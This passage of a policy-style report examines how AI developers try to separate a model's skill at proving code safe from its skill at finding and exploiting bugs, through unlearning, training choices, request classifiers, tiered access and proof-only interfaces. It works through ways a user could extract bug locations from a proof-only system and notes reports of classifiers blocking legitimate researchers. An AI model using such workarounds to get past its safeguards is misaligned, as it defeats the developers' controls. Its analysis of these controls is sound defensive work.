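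Developers can filter documents about attacks out of the training data, or train a finished model to lose what it learned from them (unlearning). Both methods require choosing which documents to target. A guide to defeating memory randomisation helps with writing exploits but rarely with writing proofs, whereas a bug report about a faulty length check helps with both because it shows how length checks go wrong. A filter can reasonably remove at most the knowledge needed for the later steps of an attack. The model would still be able to find failing inputs, because proving things about existing code requires that skill.

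In 2024 Nathaniel Li and colleagues tried unlearning on Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Its score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge fell from 44% to 28%, where guessing would give 25%, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by about one point. The model also got worse at ordinary questions about computer security. The experiment didn't test the model on proofs, and a model could forget many facts about attacks and still work out how a length changes in a loop.

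Filtering training data has worked well in biology. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed documents on biological threats before training began. The models resisted extensive later training on the subject and showed no loss of unrelated skills. Software is probably harder, because much of what an attacker needs to know is in ordinary code and bug reports.

Anthropic has tried to lower cyber skill selectively in a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7. When it released the model in April 2026, Anthropic wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", but it did not describe the method or report how much skill the model lost. Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on CyberGym, compared with 73.8% for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Such a small drop is weak evidence that these efforts worked, especially since Opus 4.7 also lost 4.4 points on a test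 of web searching, a skill Anthropic had no obvious reason to reduce. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the two models' cyber skill to be similar. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, Opus 4.7 scored 48.6% on AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's intervention may have had an effect even though the score stayed flat. Opus 4.7 was notably better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, and its cyber score might have risen too without the intervention. Comparing it with an otherwise identical copy trained without the intervention would settle this. Either way, Opus 4.7 still had considerable skill at both writing proofs and finding bugs, as its results on the Iris lemmas and on Bayer and colleagues' C programs showed.

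A milder approach is to leave cybersecurity exercises out of training. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.8 and again with Claude Opus 5. The results for Opus 4.8 looked encouraging. R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5* gives its score on a test of repairing real software as 69.2%, not very far behind Mythos Preview's 77.8%. In the Firefox test, however, Opus 4.8 wrote a working exploit in only 8.8% of trials, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview. Opus 5 followed about two months later. These are Anthropic's results with all safeguards off:

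| Model | OSS-Fuzz targets with at least a crash | Firefox exploits in 250 trials | ExploitBench exploits in 410 runs | Multi-stage operations completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.5% | 22 | 2 | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 131 | 99 | 33.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 221 | 132 | 47.0% |

Without deliberate cyber training, Opus 5 found crashes twice as often as Opus 4.8 and wrote six times as many Firefox exploits. It also completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in eight of ten attempts, about as well as Mythos 5.

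The Opus models still trail Mythos 5 at writing exploits, but leaving cyber exercises out of their training may not be the reason. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi suspects that model size also matters and argues that this approach "won't work for long". Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to attack software. Leaving out the exercises may delay skill at exploitation, but Opus 5 still matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws.

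### Sorting requests

A developer can also leave the model's skill intact and block some uses of it. Anthropic does this with classifiers, AI systems that examine requests and answers. For Claude Fable 5, a model it released to the public, Anthropic divided cybersecurity work into four classes:

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, removing stolen data, disrupting power or water supplies | Block |
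| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a network by breaking into it, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block until better access controls exist |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, repairing known flaws, translating code into safer languages | Allow |

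Formal verification is in none of these lists. Suppose one user submits the decompressor from earlier and asks for a proof that it never writes outside its 64 slots, which looks like secure coding. Another user asks for a file that makes the same program write outside them, which looks like an attack. Much of the model's work is the same for both. It looks for a condition that keeps `pos` in bounds, can't prove that the condition holds for pairs, and checks whether a file can bring the program to `pos = 63`. The first user also needs the failing file, to repair the program. The users differ in what they will do with the file, which can't be determined from either request.

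The classes also depend on how hard a flaw is to find, which nobody knows when the request arrives. A request to prove a library safe could be benign if the library is sound, low-risk if it has an obvious bug, or high-risk if it has a bug that only the strongest model can find. To classify the request correctly, the classifier would have to predict the result of the proof attempt.

Anthropic has since adopted a rule that is easier to apply. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code for anyone, but not in compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that people who search compiled code are more often attackers without access to the source. The rule makes it easier to allow proofs about source code, but it doesn't stop attackers from searching open-source libraries, because they can download the source. It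 could also block legitimate proofs about compiled code, such as those Anthropic and Theorem produced for RISC-V processors.

A classifier should have a much better chance of distinguishing proof requests from exploit requests than from requests to find vulnerabilities, because exploits involve work that few proofs require, such as getting around a browser's defences. Smart contracts are an exception, since a counterexample there can already be an exploit that steals funds. Anthropic's cyber classifiers do not cover cryptocurrency crime or wallet theft, although separate classifiers cover some of the subjects they exclude.

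Classifiers also block legitimate work. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes complaints in April 2026 from security researchers who used Claude Code. One of them, Tim Becker, tried to resume several exploit-development sessions and got the same error each time. If an earlier part of a conversation looked prohibited, Claude could reject even a simple follow-up, and the researcher had to start again. These complaints concerned exploits, but long proofs could run into the same problem, because after hours of work on a stuck proof, a session may well contain a file that crashes the program.

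On most interfaces, Fable 5.1 passes flagged requests to Opus 4.8 instead of refusing them. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 does the same with most cybersecurity tasks. If a classifier flagged part of a proof, Opus 4.8, the weaker model, would have to continue it. Opus 4.8 completed less than a quarter of Vero's projects, so the proof might fail. A user who didn't know about the switch could then mistake the failure for a sign of a bug.

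### One model with several levels of access

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. In Fable 5.1, a probe screens all traffic by examining the model's internal activity. It passes anything it flags to a second language model, and the two together determine whether to block it. Only vetted users can use Mythos 5.1, which has looser rules.

Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have the same weights, but what users can do with them differs greatly. Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 Firefox trials. Anthropic found that its classifiers fired consistently in all the cyber tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, which succeeded in 22 with its own safeguards off. The skills are therefore separated in use, though not in the weights. Anthropic describes bypassing the safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible.

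R&D World mentions in passing that OpenAI also has a cyber variant, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Such a variant could protect against theft better than Anthropic's arrangement, but only if it has its own weights, so that someone who copied the ordinary model would not get whatever the variant had learned in extra training.

In October 2026 Anthropic divided access for security professionals into three tiers. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks, and Specialized Access allows tests on systems such as power grids. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on simulated multi-stage cyber operations, with 50 trials for each set of safeguards. Without special access, the classifiers blocked every trial at the first prompt. With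 Defense Access, they blocked 46 and the model completed the other 4. With Red Team Access, they blocked none and the model completed 34 (68%). That is about the same as its success rate without any safeguards, which was 67.6% according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

A developer can adjust how much offensive skill users get without retraining the model. But complete attack operations are among the easiest cases for a classifier to recognise. A harder test would mix honest requests for proofs with disguised requests for failing inputs, then count how many honest requests the classifier blocks and how many disguised ones it allows.

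Selective training can also make looser access rules acceptable. In his post on Opus 5, thezvi writes that the model's classifiers trigger 85% less often than Fable 5's. He attributes this partly to the rule on source code and partly to Opus 5 being less dangerous. A prover that is poor at exploitation would need fewer restrictions, so fewer honest users would have their proofs interrupted.

The people who most need a prover may qualify for access. Defense Access is open to maintainers of open-source software and to individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities. An attacker could still take over one of their accounts. To make this harder, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires Defense Access users to adopt a phishing-resistant login method by 15 December 2026. Until then, the keys their software uses to reach the model expire every seven days.

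### A system that returns only proofs

A narrow interface, like the website imagined at the start of this report, returns either a checked proof or nothing. Users cannot direct the model or see the failing inputs it finds.

The Cyber Verification Program has a similar category called constrained products. A company builds a product on the model, such as a scanner, and its customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic was not yet accepting applications for these in October 2026. It did accept applications for managed services, in which a company's staff run the model and customers receive only a finished result, such as repaired code or a report of findings. Customers still learn about the bugs from a report, so these services are less strict than an interface that returns only proofs.

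Even the strict version leaks information. If the prover is strong, its failure to certify a function suggests a fault. A user can also test functions in groups. If exactly one of 1,000 functions is faulty and the prover fails only when there is a real bug, the user can find the faulty function in ten queries. The user first submits 500 functions as one program. A proof means the fault is in the other 500, and a failure means it is in the 500 submitted. The user then keeps halving the group that contains the fault until one function is left. Nine queries would not always be enough, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 512 possibilities. With ten faulty functions, repeated halving would find all of them in about 100 queries.

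Grouping works much less well with an unreliable prover. If the prover fails independently on 1% of safe functions, the chance that it can prove 500 of them together is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Nearly every large group would fail whether or not it contained the fault, so the answers would be almost useless. If the failure rate were 0.01%, the chance would be about 95%, and halving would usually work.

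Asking about the functions one at a time works sooner, because a prover that fails on only 1% of safe functions leaves only a short list to check for bugs, as in the earlier filter example. An interface that is fairly safe with today's provers could therefore become a good way to locate bugs as provers improve, even if its rules stay the same.

A successful proof can also leak information useful to an attacker. For the function with 16 slots, a prover might return the theorem that every write is in bounds if n is at most 16. The checker would accept it, and anyone reading the assumption could try n = 17. The system could prevent this by accepting only properties fixed in advance and refusing to add assumptions. But then it would also fail to verify functions that are safe wherever the program uses them, such as the half-finished length check.

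Returning a repaired program along with the proof causes a similar problem. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit after seeing a security patch, because the change shows where the old program was wrong.

An interface that returns only proofs would also hide bugs from the maintainers who need to fix them. Claude found hundreds of bugs in open-source libraries and had to repair them before it could complete the proofs. With such an interface, the maintainers of a faulty library would have received nothing, and the bugs would have remained until somebody found them another way.

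### Limits, owners and delays

Limiting the amount of code a user can check works better than limiting the number of queries, since ten queries can be enough to find a vulnerable function by repeatedly halving the collection. Halving requires proofs about 500 functions, then 250, then 125 and so on, for a total of about 1,000, the same as asking about each function separately. A limit of 100 functions a month would stop both methods from covering the whole collection quickly, while still letting the maintainer of a small library check all of it every month. Large projects would need an exception, and an attacker could spread the work over several accounts unless the developer verified users' identities.

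The system could also tell the owner about a failure at once and everyone else after a delay of, say, 90 days. It would have to delay news of a successful proof by the same amount for everyone else, because otherwise they could infer a failure when no proof arrived. If each round of halving took 90 days, ten rounds would take about two and a half years.

However, a user who knows that exactly one function is faulty can send all ten queries at once. The user numbers the functions from 0 to 999 in ten-digit binary and makes one group for each digit position, containing every function with a 1 in that position. If the proof for a group fails, the faulty function's number has a 1 there; if it succeeds, the number has a 0. The ten results give the full number, so the user waits only 90 days. This method submits more code than halving, nearly 5,000 functions counting repeats, so a limit on code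 would still help.

A delay works better against the bit-by-bit search for a failing input, because each query depends on the previous answer. The 64-query search from earlier would take almost 16 years. But once attackers know which function is faulty, they can study it directly and have little need for the rest of the search. The delay mainly helps by giving the owner time to repair the flaw. That time often seems to be too short, since few of the flaws Anthropic reported had known repairs by early November.

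Restricting the system to owners would solve most of these problems for private code. Owners are supposed to learn about the bugs in their code, so there would be little reason to hide the failing inputs from them. Anthropic already limits its verified users to security work on their own organisation's code, products and infrastructure. Such a rule is difficult to apply to open-source libraries. A library's maintainer is clearly entitled to ask for a proof, but arguably so are the thousands of companies that include the library in their products. The restriction would keep out few people if all those companies qualified, but if only the maintainer did, the proofs would depend on a volunteer's spare time.

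### If defenders go first

One reply is that separation matters less if defenders get the prover before attackers do. Suppose both sides have the same perfect prover. On the function with no length check, both find the message with n = 17. Once the defender installs a repaired version with a proof that every write is in bounds, the attacker's prover can only confirm this. Even a much stronger model won't find an out-of-bounds write, because none exists. Ordinary repairs don't offer this protection, since a better bug finder may still turn up another flaw of the same kind. On this view, a developer needs to withhold the prover only until the proofs are in place.

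Anthropic makes a related argument about vulnerability finding, citing the security community's long-held view that vulnerability reports help defenders, who learn what to fix, more than they help attackers. Anthropic also gave selected defenders a head start with its Mythos models. According to Help Net Security, these partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. Reviewers or partners rated more than 33,000 of them high or critical. ETV Bharat adds that the partners' figures come from only 33 reports and that organisations sorted their findings in different ways. The totals show that a head start can be productive, but they don't measure how many flaws remain, which a proof would establish for one property of one component.

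Proof improves security slowly, though, because an attacker needs only one flaw in a component that nobody has proved. For example, a company might depend on 200 components, each with an independent 5% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker could use. If the company proves 150 of them free of such flaws, the chance that the other 50 have none is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Even with 195 proved, the chance that the rest have none is only 77%. Companies can improve these odds by starting with the components that handle data from strangers.

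Defenders also have to install the repaired software, because a proof of the new code does not protect a website that is still running the old version. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84*, PHP's maintainers announced an emergency update on 20 October 2026, after the discovery of the PHP attack, and released the repairs the next day. The National Security Agency urged website owners to install them at once or take their sites offline. After the announcement, Cloudflare detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaws.

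Some equipment takes much longer to update than a website. The newsletter reports that researchers at the security company Claroty used AI to write working exploits for supermarket refrigeration systems in 28 minutes, for about $6. Even if a replacement were proved safe, somebody would still have to install it in every shop.

Temporary protection can help during the wait. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026) describes Shirudo, an open-source tool that uses AI to write small programs that shield a Linux system from an exploit without taking it out of service. The shields use eBPF, a part of Linux that checks that programs are safe to run before letting them into the kernel. That check doesn't establish that a shield blocks every way of exploiting the flaw.

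A proof rules out only the flaws that its specification describes. The repaired loop with 16 slots could still read past the end of a short message, and the contract that let Mallory double her coins could have been proved memory-safe. When developers discover that a specification omits a property, they have to add it, repair the code, prove the code again and persuade users to update. Meanwhile, attackers with an equally good prover can search for violations of that property.
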